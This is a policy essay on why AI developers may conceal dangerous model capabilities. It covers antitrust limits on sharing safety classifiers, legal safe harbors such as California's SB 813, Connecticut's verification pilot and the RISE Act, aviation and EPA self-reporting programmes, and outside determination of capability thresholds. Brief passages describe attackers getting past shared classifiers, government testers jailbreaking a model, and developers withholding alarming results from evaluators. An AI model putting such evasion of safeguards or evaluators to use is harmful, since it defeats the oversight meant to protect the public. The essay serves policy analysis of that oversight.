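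Congress may settle the antitrust question by statute. Gold's September 2026 article, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports an attempt to do so. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, describes a proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. OpenAI told reporters that it needed no waiver for its own safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

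Under antitrust law, agreeing to delay a release is riskier for developers than agreeing to share a safeguard. If several developers promised not to release a model until all of them had installed the same classifier, a court could treat the promise as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that agreements to slow development raise significant antitrust problems and that an existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still treated this as an open question, asking contributors whether coordinated slowdowns needed special protection. Antitrust law therefore gives developers little reason to refuse to share a safeguard, though it is a real obstacle to private agreements that would lower D. Sharing a safeguard could still raise antitrust problems if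 its owners used it to shut out smaller competitors.

### Whether a common safeguard is a common weakness

If every developer uses the same classifier, a flaw in it exposes all their models at once. Cunningham and colleagues found that two similar classifiers were more likely to make the same mistakes than a classifier and a probe were.

Variety in safeguards between companies protects the public less than one might expect, because an attacker needs only one capable model with a weak safeguard. Suppose five developers each use a different safeguard, and each safeguard independently has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. The chance that at least one model is exposed is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five share one such safeguard, the chance falls to 10%, although a failure would expose all five models. A shared safeguard would also attract more attackers, so its chance of failing might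 be higher, but it would have to be about four times as high to cancel the advantage. One repair would also protect every developer. Developers could combine a shared classifier with their own probes, which they would have to train separately anyway.

Releasing a safeguard openly is also dangerous because attackers can download and study it. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method for this reason. Developers can reduce the danger by sharing sensitive tools only with one another, as the Forum plans to do, or by combining a public model with a confidential policy. However, private sharing excludes companies outside the group, including careless newcomers that may need the safeguard most.

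### Where sharing helps least

Classifiers suit companies that run their own models, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model without the classifier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined what the developers of popular open-weight models reported about their safeguards. Even the report on OpenAI's gpt-oss did not mention several techniques the researchers looked for. Developers of open-weight models would gain more from shared methods for removing dangerous material from training data, because that protection is harder for users to switch off. DNA screening would also still work when weights are public.

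A thief who steals a closed model's weights can also run the model without the classifier. Developers can tell one another about attackers and share security designs, such as Anthropic's limits on how fast data can leave its systems, but each has to protect its own computers and watch its own staff. A free classifier would barely have shortened the pause that Karnofsky feared at the higher thresholds, because the main obstacle there was securing the weights against theft by states.

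## Legal protection for developers that disclose a risk

A developer with a good classifier can still be sued if somebody gets past the classifier and causes harm. The victim's lawyers will want to show the jury any document in which the developer admitted that its model was dangerous. A *liability safe harbor* is a rule that reduces or removes a developer's legal liability if the developer meets stated conditions, such as disclosing a risk promptly. In the worked example, a safe harbor lowers L, the legal cost of having the risk on record.

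### How a written concession can hurt a developer

Most American lawsuits over a company's carelessness are negligence claims, in which the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. An AI developer sued over a cyberattack would naturally argue that a criminal caused the damage and that nobody could have expected the crime. That argument is much weaker if the developer wrote months earlier that its model could help with this kind of attack.

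Judges also weigh the price of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't have one either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. In the earlier invented example, safeguards costing $40 million would prevent an expected $90 million of harm. A developer that knew this and skipped the safeguards would struggle to defend its decision as reasonable, and a concession helps a victim prove that the developer knew.

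A concession can matter in three other kinds of claim:

- **Failure to warn.** A company can be liable for not warning people about a danger that it knew about or should have known about. Publishing the concession may count as the warning, so here it can help the developer. But a warning to customers does little for a stranger whom somebody attacks with the model.
- **Punitive damages.** A court can order a company to pay more than the victim lost, as a punishment. The victim usually has to prove something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a known danger. A concession makes it much easier to prove that the developer knew.
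- **Securities claims.** Shareholders can sue a public company that misled them about something important. If the share price falls after a concession, their lawyers will ask when managers first knew and what they were telling investors at the time.

Denial isn't legally safe either. A court can ask what a careful developer would have known, and the victim's lawyers can demand the company's test results and internal messages. A false denial may also mislead shareholders more seriously than a late concession would. L therefore covers only the *extra* exposure from a concession, which may be small if the damaging test results are already in the company's files. A developer could avoid creating such results by testing less, which would leave everybody less informed.

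### How disclosure can help a developer in court

Kierans and colleagues argue that openness about risks usually lowers a responsible company's legal exposure. American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, so voluntary standards, such as the US government's framework for managing AI risk, may carry legal weight. A developer that can show it followed one has evidence that it acted with care.

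The best evidence they cite is research on nuclear power by Decker and Rauhut, who worked with judges, lawyers and insurers and concluded that thorough records of how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. This supports keeping careful records, but it is only indirect evidence about concessions, because a record of good management reflects better on a company than a statement that its product could help somebody build a weapon.

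Still, a developer can't easily show that it took sensible precautions against a danger if it has recorded that the model is harmless. A developer with strong safeguards may therefore gain more in court than it loses by admitting the danger, but for one with weak safeguards, the admission mostly shows that it knew about the danger and did too little. L is therefore probably highest for the companies whose admissions the public most needs to hear.

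### Five kinds of protection

People use "safe harbor" for several legal devices that do very different things.

| Device | What the developer gains | What others can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from suit | It defeats a claim even if it was careless | Sue only over conduct that the law excludes, such as fraud or recklessness |
| Rebuttable presumption of due care | The court assumes that it was careful | Win by proving that it wasn't |
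| Reduced penalties for self-reported violations | It pays a smaller fine to the government | Sue for the full value of their losses |
| Bar on using the disclosure as evidence | Nobody can use the disclosure in court to prove that it was at fault | Prove the same facts in other ways |
| Protection for outside researchers | Nothing | Bring any claim against the developer that they could bring before |

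An evidence bar matches L most closely, because it removes the extra legal exposure from the concession but leaves the developer liable for the harm. American law already treats repairs similarly. Under a federal rule of evidence, a victim can't prove negligence by showing that a company fixed a hazard after the accident. Without that rule, a company might leave a hazard alone for fear that fixing it would look like an admission.

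Such a bar has to be narrow. If it covered the test results behind an admission, a developer could attach its most damaging documents to a disclosure to stop victims from using them against it.

Regulators have long offered reduced penalties in aviation and environmental law, but these don't protect developers from private lawsuits. They could also make false denials more attractive. If a developer that had falsely denied a capability could halve F, its loss from being found out, by confessing when exposure looked likely, F would fall from $500 million to $250 million. A false denial would then cost only 0.2 × 250 = $50 million on average. The protection therefore has to depend on prompt disclosure.

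Connecticut already uses two of these ideas in a law that covers companion chatbots and automated employment decisions, among other things. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, reports that the law presumes a company used reasonable care if it met the law's requirements. The law also gives a defence to companies that find their own violations through red-teaming and fix them within 60 days. This defence rewards companies for looking for their own violations, as a safe harbor for concessions should.

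### What became of California's SB 813

California came closest to offering AI developers broad legal protection. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the original plan, under which a developer could earn protection from injury lawsuits by meeting standards set by a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes the protection in an earlier version of the bill as a legal presumption, which would make it weaker than immunity.

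The bill became law, although AI Frontiers reports that it failed. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the legislature's text and record of actions, shows that the governor approved it on 9 September 2026 and that it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the same date and chapter number. However, the shield was removed before the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis written for a hearing on 1 July, describes a plan for a state commission to write standards for auditors, with no shield for developers that met them.

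The final law is milder still. It drops the commission, whose seven members the California Chamber of Commerce had said were too few to master so many industries. A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

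The law doesn't require a developer to disclose anything to the public. A developer that chooses to have an audit will have to show the auditor its internal controls. The IVO must report each year on its own methods, finances and governance, but it doesn't have to list the dangerous capabilities it has found.

The law gives developers very little protection. If somebody sues a developer over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor performed an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A judge might well have let a jury hear about the audit even without this law. Under the law, failing to meet one of its standards also doesn't by itself make anybody liable.

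The law has no exceptions for reckless or dishonest developers, but such exceptions are hardly necessary because it gives developers so little protection. A jury can hear about the audit and still find the developer negligent, and the law does not stop a victim from using the developer's concession as evidence.

SB 813 is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants a strong shield. The non-profit Fathom sponsored the bill, and the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7 before the July hearing. But the final version, which the Senate accepted by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August, contained no shield.

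### Connecticut's verification pilot

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organizations. Each must propose which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable, and how it will measure success. The pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

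A developer that wants its model verified must make its participation transparent to the public, but the act doesn't explicitly require it to publish a threshold finding. If the developer materially changes the model's training data or intended use, the verifier must reassess the model and may suspend the verification.

The developer can show its verification to the court when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, but only if the harm falls within the scope the state approved. For example, a developer whose verification covers data leaks can't use it to defend itself after a cyberattack. In a state enforcement case, the verification is inadmissible and creates no presumption or defence. A developer also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, materially misled the verifier, or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

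A developer can admit that a model is dangerous and still earn verification under this policy, because the verifier assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A policy that rewards a developer for finding no danger doesn't allow for such an admission. However, verification gives the developer only a piece of favourable evidence, and the other side can still use the admission against it, so L would probably fall by much less than the full $30 million.

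The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. If no one has sued over a verified model by then, the evaluation will have no evidence on whether verification helps in court.

### The RISE Act

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* would give AI developers immunity from a narrow set of claims. It would protect a developer when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists it as still in committee.

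In return, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both current. The model card describes the product's training data, testing, limitations and protections against errors. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. The developer may remove trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and it must justify each removal in writing. It must also tell professionals about known limitations and ways the product can fail.

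Immunity doesn't cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The developer must also update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it misses the deadline and the omission then causes harm, it loses immunity for that product.

The RISE Act would give almost no protection to a developer that admits a model has a dangerous capability. It covers only errors that occur when a professional uses the product to serve a client, and it defines an error as an output that is false, misleading or incomplete, or as a failure to do what the product claims to do. If a model gave a terrorist correct instructions, the Act wouldn't protect the developer, because the instructions wouldn't be an error and the terrorist wouldn't be a professional serving a client.

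The RISE Act's structure would be easier to reuse than its subject matter. A similar law could give a developer some protection if it published a threshold finding before release, updated the finding within 30 days of contrary evidence, and justified anything it left out. But the RISE Act's deadline starts when a developer discovers a problem, so a developer that doesn't look for new problems can keep its immunity. A version for dangerous capabilities would also need to require regular testing.

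### The safe harbor in the auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a safe harbor for auditors and outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith. An auditor usually has far less money than the company it examines. If the company might sue over a critical report that hurts its share price, the auditor may refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where audits are most needed. Researchers also fear that a developer will suspend their accounts for testing its safeguards.

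The proposal would protect testers from lawsuits and suspensions. They would have to disclose their findings responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive information, and break no other laws. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers could promise much of this protection without waiting for legislation.

None of this lowers L, the developer's loss from conceding, because it protects the tester rather than the developer. It is still useful because it could make denial riskier. More outsiders would be willing to test models and publish what they find, which would raise *q*, the chance that a false denial comes to light.

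Brundage and colleagues are much more cautious about legal shields for developers. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way the developer couldn't plausibly have prevented, even with the best available practices. They warn that granting a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everybody worse off.

### The worked example without the legal cost

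In the worked example, a perfect safe harbor cuts L from $30 million to zero. Conceding then costs 40 + 100 + 0 + 10 = $150 million, but a false denial still costs only $100 million on average, so the developer denies. It would concede only if the chance of exposure were above 30%, compared with 36% without the harbor.

The safe harbor matters more if something else has already lowered the other costs of conceding. In the earlier case where rivals also concede, conceding costs $110 million. Removing the legal cost would reduce that to $80 million, which is less than the cost of denying.

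Besides setting L to zero, immunity can remove the liability for harm that a developer faces whatever it says about its model. The worked example leaves this liability out because it is the same whether or not the developer concedes. If only developers that concede receive immunity, escaping this liability gives them another reason to do so. In the example, escaping it would have to be worth more than $50 million to make the developer tell the truth. Immunity this broad might work, but it would also remove much of the developer's financial reason to prevent the harm.

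### Objections to protecting developers

**Victims may go uncompensated.** If a developer is immune, the people its model helped to injure bear the loss. The nuclear industry combined a limit on liability with insurance. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability for radiological accidents at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Victims get paid quickly, but the damage could far exceed the cap. AI Frontiers proposes mandatory insurance for AI developers, though as an alternative to letting them hire their own verifiers. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the ordinary risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. A law can avoid much of the problem by using an evidence bar or a presumption instead of immunity, since victims can still sue under both.

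**Developers may take less care if they have immunity.** Suppose a model without safeguards has a 1% chance of contributing to a $10 billion attack, and the developer would have to pay $6 billion of this, which is all it has. Its expected liability is $60 million. Safeguards that cost $40 million and remove 90% of the danger would reduce that liability by $54 million, so they are worth building. With complete immunity, the developer would pay nothing for an attack either way, so the safeguards would save it no money. If it gets immunity only after installing them, it again has a financial reason to build them. Somebody then has to judge whether they are good enough, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that a developer can gain a lot by judging itself.

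**Disclosure may become a formality.** If a vague warning is enough to protect a developer, lawyers will attach one to every model, and nobody will be able to tell from the warnings which models are dangerous. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that officials overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" while formal compliance continued. A law can make empty disclosure harder by requiring the test, the result and the safeguard for each capability, and by protecting the developer only against claims about the risk it described. Even so, a developer could admit to every capability as a precaution, and the public would learn little from this unless each admission also obliged the developer to do something.

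**Fear of lawsuits may not be what discourages disclosure.** The pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic came from the prospect of a pause. OpenAI conceded the High level for GPT-5.3-Codex and the Critical level for Astra without any special protection from lawsuits. These cases suggest that legal exposure isn't decisive at companies willing to publish their findings. They provide less evidence about companies that disclose less, and a developer that withheld a finding on its lawyers' advice would be unlikely to explain why. With such weak evidence that legal protection would help, a legislature has little reason to give up victims' rights. It could more easily justify a narrow rule against using disclosures as evidence, because victims would lose less if fear of lawsuits turned out not to be the problem.

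### A disclosed danger and weak safeguards

Suppose a developer publishes a finding that its model may help amateurs break into hospital networks. The developer's testers get past the model's safeguards in an afternoon, but the developer releases the model anyway. Two months later, a criminal uses the model to shut down a chain of hospitals, and the chain sues the developer.

If the law grants immunity in return for disclosure alone, the developer wins unless the hospitals can prove recklessness or other conduct that the immunity doesn't cover. Because it disclosed the danger, the developer avoids liability even though it was careless about preventing it.

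If the law presumes that the developer took due care, the hospitals start at a disadvantage but can win by obtaining the testers' results. A reduced penalty helps the developer only if the state also fines it. Protection for outside researchers wouldn't affect the lawsuit, though a researcher who felt safe publishing might have exposed the weakness before the attack.

The actual laws would give this developer little help. The RISE Act wouldn't apply, because the user was a criminal and the model worked correctly. In Connecticut, a verification covering cyberattacks could count in the developer's favour, unless the developer had hidden the test results from the verifier, ignored a required correction or acted recklessly. In California, a jury could consider an audit and still find the developer negligent. The developer would also fail Brundage and colleagues' test, since better safeguards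 might have prevented the misuse.

An evidence bar gives the most sensible result on the main question. The hospitals couldn't use the published finding to prove fault, but they could use the failed safeguard tests and the decision to release the model. The developer would have to pay damages for its weak safeguards, but publishing the finding wouldn't increase the amount.

But the bar would make it harder to punish the developer. The strongest argument for punitive damages is that the company knew about the danger and released the model anyway, and the published finding is the clearest proof of what it knew. The hospitals might be able to prove the same thing from internal messages. A legislature could let victims use the finding to claim compensation but not punitive damages, or the reverse. Either way, developers would still have some reason to fear admitting a danger in writing.

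## What protection for self-reporting achieved in aviation and environmental law

Connecticut's verification pilot program doesn't start until October 2027, so nobody will know for years whether protection from lawsuits makes AI developers more candid. But American aircraft pilots have had some protection for reporting their own mistakes since 1976, and polluting companies have had some since 1995.

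### When reporting costs less than silence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to an economic model in which the authorities catch only some offenders. In its simplest form, an offender reports if

r ≤ p × s

where r is the sanction for reporting, p is the chance that the authorities would otherwise find out, and s is the sanction if they do. The AI developer in the worked example faces a similar choice, with q × F on the right. But r is only an official penalty, while the developer's cost of conceding also includes safeguards and lost business.

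Suppose a factory has spilled chemicals. The fine is $1 million if the regulator finds out, and the chance of that is 10%, so staying silent costs the owner $100,000 on average. If the fine for reporting is just under $100,000, the owner reports. Spilling still costs the owner almost as much as before, so the lower fine hardly weakens the deterrent. The regulator also saves the cost of finding the spill, and the owner faces a known fine instead of the risk of a much larger one.

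Now suppose the chance of detection is only 1%. An owner who stays silent then pays $10,000 on average, so the regulator has to cut the fine for a reported spill to that amount, which will hardly discourage spills. If there is no chance of detection, even a full waiver gives the owner no reason to report, and the prospect of a clean-up bill is a reason not to.

Offenders in this model already know what they have done. A real company often has to look for its violations, and looking can be risky because an employee may leak the results or a court may demand them. If testing raises the factory's chance of detection from 10% to 40%, its expected fine rises from $100,000 to $400,000, and the owner may prefer not to test. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) examines this problem and proposes making the fine depend on the company's efforts to investigate. In this example,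 reducing the fine to $250,000 for companies that tested would bring the expected fine back to $100,000.

### Pilots who report to NASA

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can suspend a pilot's licence, invited people to report safety problems. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said a reporting system would work only if someone other than the FAA received the information. The union suggested NASA, which does aviation research and cannot punish pilots. The FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported.

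The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA runs it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can report an incident they were involved in or saw. NASA keeps their identities confidential.

Two rules protect a pilot who reports. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the report in an enforcement action, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. This resembles the evidence bar discussed for AI developers, since the FAA can still prove the violation in other ways. If it does, a second rule waives the fine or suspension on conditions set out in an FAA circular, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and a NASA (2021) presentation quote:

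- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot lacked qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The system received 91,970 reports in 2016 and had received more than 1,485,000 in total by September 2017, according to NASA (2017). By then, NASA had issued more than 6,350 hazard alerts, about one for every 230 reports. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* put the volume at 100,000 reports a year in 2025.

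The jump from no reports to tens of thousands a year is strong evidence that people had information they were unwilling to give the FAA. The new system changed who received the reports and offered immunity at the same time, so the jump doesn't show how much each contributed. The offer also fits Kaplow and Shavell's condition well, because a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may have noticed, and filling in a form takes almost no effort.

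The effect on safety is much harder to measure. AOPA's Jim McClay calls the system one of the most effective tools for spotting dangerous trends before they cause accidents, though his members benefit from its immunity. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment have improved too. The reports can't show the effect either, because a rise in reports about one hazard may mean that it is getting worse or that more people are reporting it. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against drawing statistical conclusions from them. The alerts show that NASA learned about hazards, but nobody can count the accidents that would have happened without the alerts.

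### Polluters who report to the regulator

Under the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Audit Policy, issued in December 1995 and revised in 2000, a company identifies itself and reports its violation directly to the agency that could punish it.

The EPA divides a fine into two parts. The economic-benefit part takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule, such as the money it saved by not installing a filter. The gravity part is the punishment. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), the EPA waives the whole gravity part if a company finds the violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days without prompting, fixes it within 60 days, takes steps to prevent a repeat, and cooperates. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation another way gets a 75% reduction in the gravity part. Repeated violations and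 those that caused or may cause serious harm don't qualify.

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA presented this as a success. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* reports that the agency's only formal evaluation was a voluntary survey of a few participating companies in 1999.

Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that the companies had disclosed with about 21,300 that the EPA had pursued in the ordinary way. The disclosed violations came from the 137 completed cases from 1994 to 1999 for which the researchers had the necessary records.

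| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Ordinary agency cases | Ordinary court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of reporting and record-keeping rules | 91.5% | 17.7% | 3.6% |
| Violations of the Clean Water Act | 6.6% | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

A paperwork violation can be serious, for instance if firefighters don't know that a burning building is full of toxic chemicals, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared fines. The fines suggest that the disclosed violations were less severe. Pfaff and Sanchirico had no recorded fine for about half the ordinary cases, but they say their conclusion would hold even if all the missing fines were zero.

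The way the EPA calculates its discount may explain much of this. A company that discloses a violation still pays the economic-benefit part of the fine, so it gains from disclosure only if the waived share of the fine is greater than its chance of escaping detection. Suppose that chance is 90%. If a record-keeping violation carries a $100,000 fine and the EPA waives 98% of it, the company pays $2,000 if it discloses and an average of $10,000 if it doesn't. If illegal emissions carry a $1 million fine and the EPA waives 40%, the company pays $600,000 if it discloses and an average of $100,000 if it doesn't. The company would therefore report the record-keeping violation but not the emissions.

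In one well-known case that fits this pattern, the telephone company GTE disclosed, among other things, that it had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. The EPA waived $2.38 million and GTE paid $52,264. But Pfaff and Sanchirico knew how the fine was divided in only eight of the disclosed cases, too few for a proper test. They also suggest that some companies may have confessed to trivial violations to distract the regulator from serious ones, and that companies may have feared private lawsuits over emissions, which the policy does not prevent. The policy's exclusion of serious harm must also have kept some of the worst violations from being disclosed.

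### Who discloses, and how they behave afterwards

Disclosure could still be useful if it helped a regulator identify companies that police themselves well. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) tested this with facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. It examined whether those that had disclosed a violation and promised to police themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and whether regulators inspected them less.

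On average, facilities that disclosed violations improved, and regulators reduced their scrutiny of them. But the evidence for both effects came from facilities with clean records. Facilities with a history of violations showed no significant improvement, and regulators didn't significantly reduce their scrutiny of them. The later version, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), reports better compliance and environmental performance among companies that disclosed, and its summary doesn't limit this finding to those with clean records. Companies choose whether to disclose, so some of the improvement may have come from managers who were already trying to do better.

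In other work on the Audit Policy, the same two researchers found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no such effect. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed violations between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that had not used the policy but had been caught breaking environmental law. The companies that were caught had probably been inspected more than most, so inspections might encourage disclosure without producing any difference between the two groups. The study also found, as Pfaff and Sanchirico did, that companies mostly used the policy to disclose violations of reporting requirements. Large companies in the study used it more than small ones.

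Later research by Short, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, suggests that surveillance also matters after a company has promised to police itself. Across hundreds of industrial facilities, watching companies did more to make that promise meaningful than warning them did.

By August 2001, 26 American states had gone further than the EPA, with laws that kept a company's environmental audits out of court, gave it immunity for violations it reported, or did both. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. Keeping audits confidential and granting limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, apparently because companies audited themselves more. Sweeping immunity increased pollution because companies had less reason to prevent it. This is the best evidence here that the effect of legal protection depends on its breadth. It also counts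 somewhat against the worry that protecting test results, as well as admissions, must harm the public. However, states that chose different laws may have differed in other ways too.

### What carries over to AI

A developer that admits a model has a dangerous capability has usually broken no rule, so the state has no fine to waive. The FAA and the EPA forgive past acts, but a finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold describes what it can do whenever somebody uses it. The closest equivalent in aviation is an incident that shows a pilot to be incompetent, which ASRS excludes because forgiving the pilot wouldn't make the next flight any safer. Similarly, a developer that reports a dangerous capability still has to guard against it. The EPA's exclusion for violations that may cause serious harm would suit AI even less, because it would rule out protection for almost every admission.

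These programmes are a better model for reporting safeguard failures. The eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its chemical and biological classifiers, for example, was a specific fault that the company could find, report and repair. A state could waive part of the fine for breaking a safety framework if the developer reported such a fault within 21 days and fixed it within 60. That should make developers more candid about their safeguards but would do little to get them to admit new capabilities.

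NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among 100,000 reports a year, but AI developers would mostly lose that protection because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A report that described a new model's hacking ability in useful detail would probably identify its developer. A government could still have one body receive findings and another impose penalties, and forbid the first to pass the findings on. Confidential reporting would be more practical for a developer's employees, who are numerous and in a position more like a pilot's. An employee could tell an outside body that managers had left out an awkward test result, although the company might guess who had reported it if only four people had seen the result. Such reports would make it riskier for a company to falsely deny a dangerous capability, but they wouldn't reduce the consequences it faces for admitting one.

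Legal protection also covers too little of what a developer stands to lose. The EPA could waive 98% of GTE's fine, but in the worked example legal exposure makes up only about 17% of the cost of conceding. A study of 618 investigations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission suggests that official forgiveness can do little about commercial losses. Only a quarter of the investigations led to enforcement, but Today's General Counsel's *Moral* reports that when companies disclosed they were under investigation, their share prices fell and their chief executives often lost their jobs, even if the commission cleared the company. The loss from a concession could be smaller, however, because a dangerous capability doesn't suggest wrongdoing the way an investigation does.

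Kaplow and Shavell's condition still applies, and it is hard to satisfy for AI. In the worked example, at the 5% chance of exposure assumed earlier for the grey zone, silence would cost the developer only $25 million on average, while conceding would cost $150 million even with full legal protection. Leniency therefore can't do much until detection and penalties make silence riskier.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's remedy for the fear of testing also applies to AI, which suggests that a developer that tested thoroughly and made an honest mistake should face a lower penalty than one that barely tested. The reduction couldn't extend to a developer that found the danger and hid it, or developers could use thorough testing to reduce their penalty for lying.

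Toffel and Short raise a complication for any attempt to make disclosure less burdensome. A disclosure shows that a company is trustworthy only if it imposes a burden that a less scrupulous company wouldn't accept. If admitting a dangerous capability imposed no burden, a regulator would learn about the model but little about its developer, and would have no reason to grant the developer the lighter inspections that EPA regulators gave to facilities with clean records.

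If a government protected AI developers that reported problems, it should expect many reports about minor faults and about capabilities for which safeguards already existed. A high count would be as misleading as the EPA's. A better check, based on Pfaff and Sanchirico's comparison, would be to have outsiders test the same models and see whether the problems they find are more serious than those the developers reported.

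## Having an outside body decide whether a threshold is crossed

A government could require a *third-party determination*, in which a body outside the company decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and the company has to accept the decision. This differs from having outsiders test a model to check its developer's report, because the developer still writes that report. Many arrangements now promise independent evaluation of AI models, but hardly any provide for third-party determination.

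### Four ways for outsiders to get involved

Suppose a developer judges that its new model is below its threshold for cyberattacks. Outsiders can play four different roles:

- **Outside testing.** They run their own tests on the model and report the results. The developer decides what the results mean.
- **Outside review.** They read the developer's evidence and comment on whether it supports the conclusion. The conclusion stands unless the developer changes it.
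- **Compliance audit.** They check whether the developer did what its framework or the law required, such as running every test it had promised. A developer that followed the procedure can pass even if its finding is wrong.
- **Third-party determination.** They decide whether the model is below the threshold, and the developer's duties depend on their answer.

Companies and politicians use "audit", "evaluation" and "verification" for all four arrangements, so readers can rarely tell from the name which one is meant. The clearer difference is in what happens when the outsider disagrees with the developer. A bad test result or critical review may embarrass the company, and a failed audit may lead to a fine, but only a determination replaces the company's finding.

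### What a binding finding would change

When an outside body decides whether a threshold is crossed, the developer no longer has to speak against its own interest. A team that fears a bad result can still look for faults in the test, but it has to persuade someone who loses nothing if the model turns out to be dangerous. The developer's legal risk may also fall, because the record contains an outsider's opinion rather than the company's own admission. The reduction is probably small, since a developer that has read the opinion can hardly claim it didn't know.

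If the outside body finds that the model has crossed the threshold, the developer still faces the other costs. In the worked example it loses up to $180 million, so it still wants the body to find that the model hasn't crossed. The developer also controls much of what the outsiders see. It supplies the model and the records of earlier tests, and it may decide which version they get, how long they have, and whether they can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

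Suppose the body would find the model over the threshold 90% of the time if the developer cooperated fully, but only 40% of the time if the developer held back its most alarming test runs. Cooperating would cost an average of 0.9 × $180 million = $162 million. Holding back would cost an average of 0.4 × $180 million = $72 million, plus the risk of exposure. If that risk is the usual 0.2 chance of losing $500 million, holding back costs $172 million, so the developer narrowly prefers to cooperate. It would hide the results if the chance of exposure were below 0.18. When the developer made the finding itself, it told the truth only if that chance was above 0.36, so with these invented numbers, having an outside body decide halves the chance of exposure needed to keep the developer honest.

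The body could also put the burden of proof on the developer, by treating a model as over the threshold until the evidence shows otherwise. The developer would then gain nothing by refusing access or giving testers too little time, though it could still gain by hiding a particular bad result. But some harmless models would need expensive safeguards because nobody could prove them harmless.

### Government testers without a veto

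The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are obvious candidates to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because both are public bodies that have tested unreleased models. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes their first joint test, in 2024, when both were called AI Safety Institutes. An updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. Testers also used jailbreaks to get answers the model should have refused. The institutes compared the scores with those of three other models, but someone still had to decide whether completing 36% of apprentice-level tasks was a dangerous capability.

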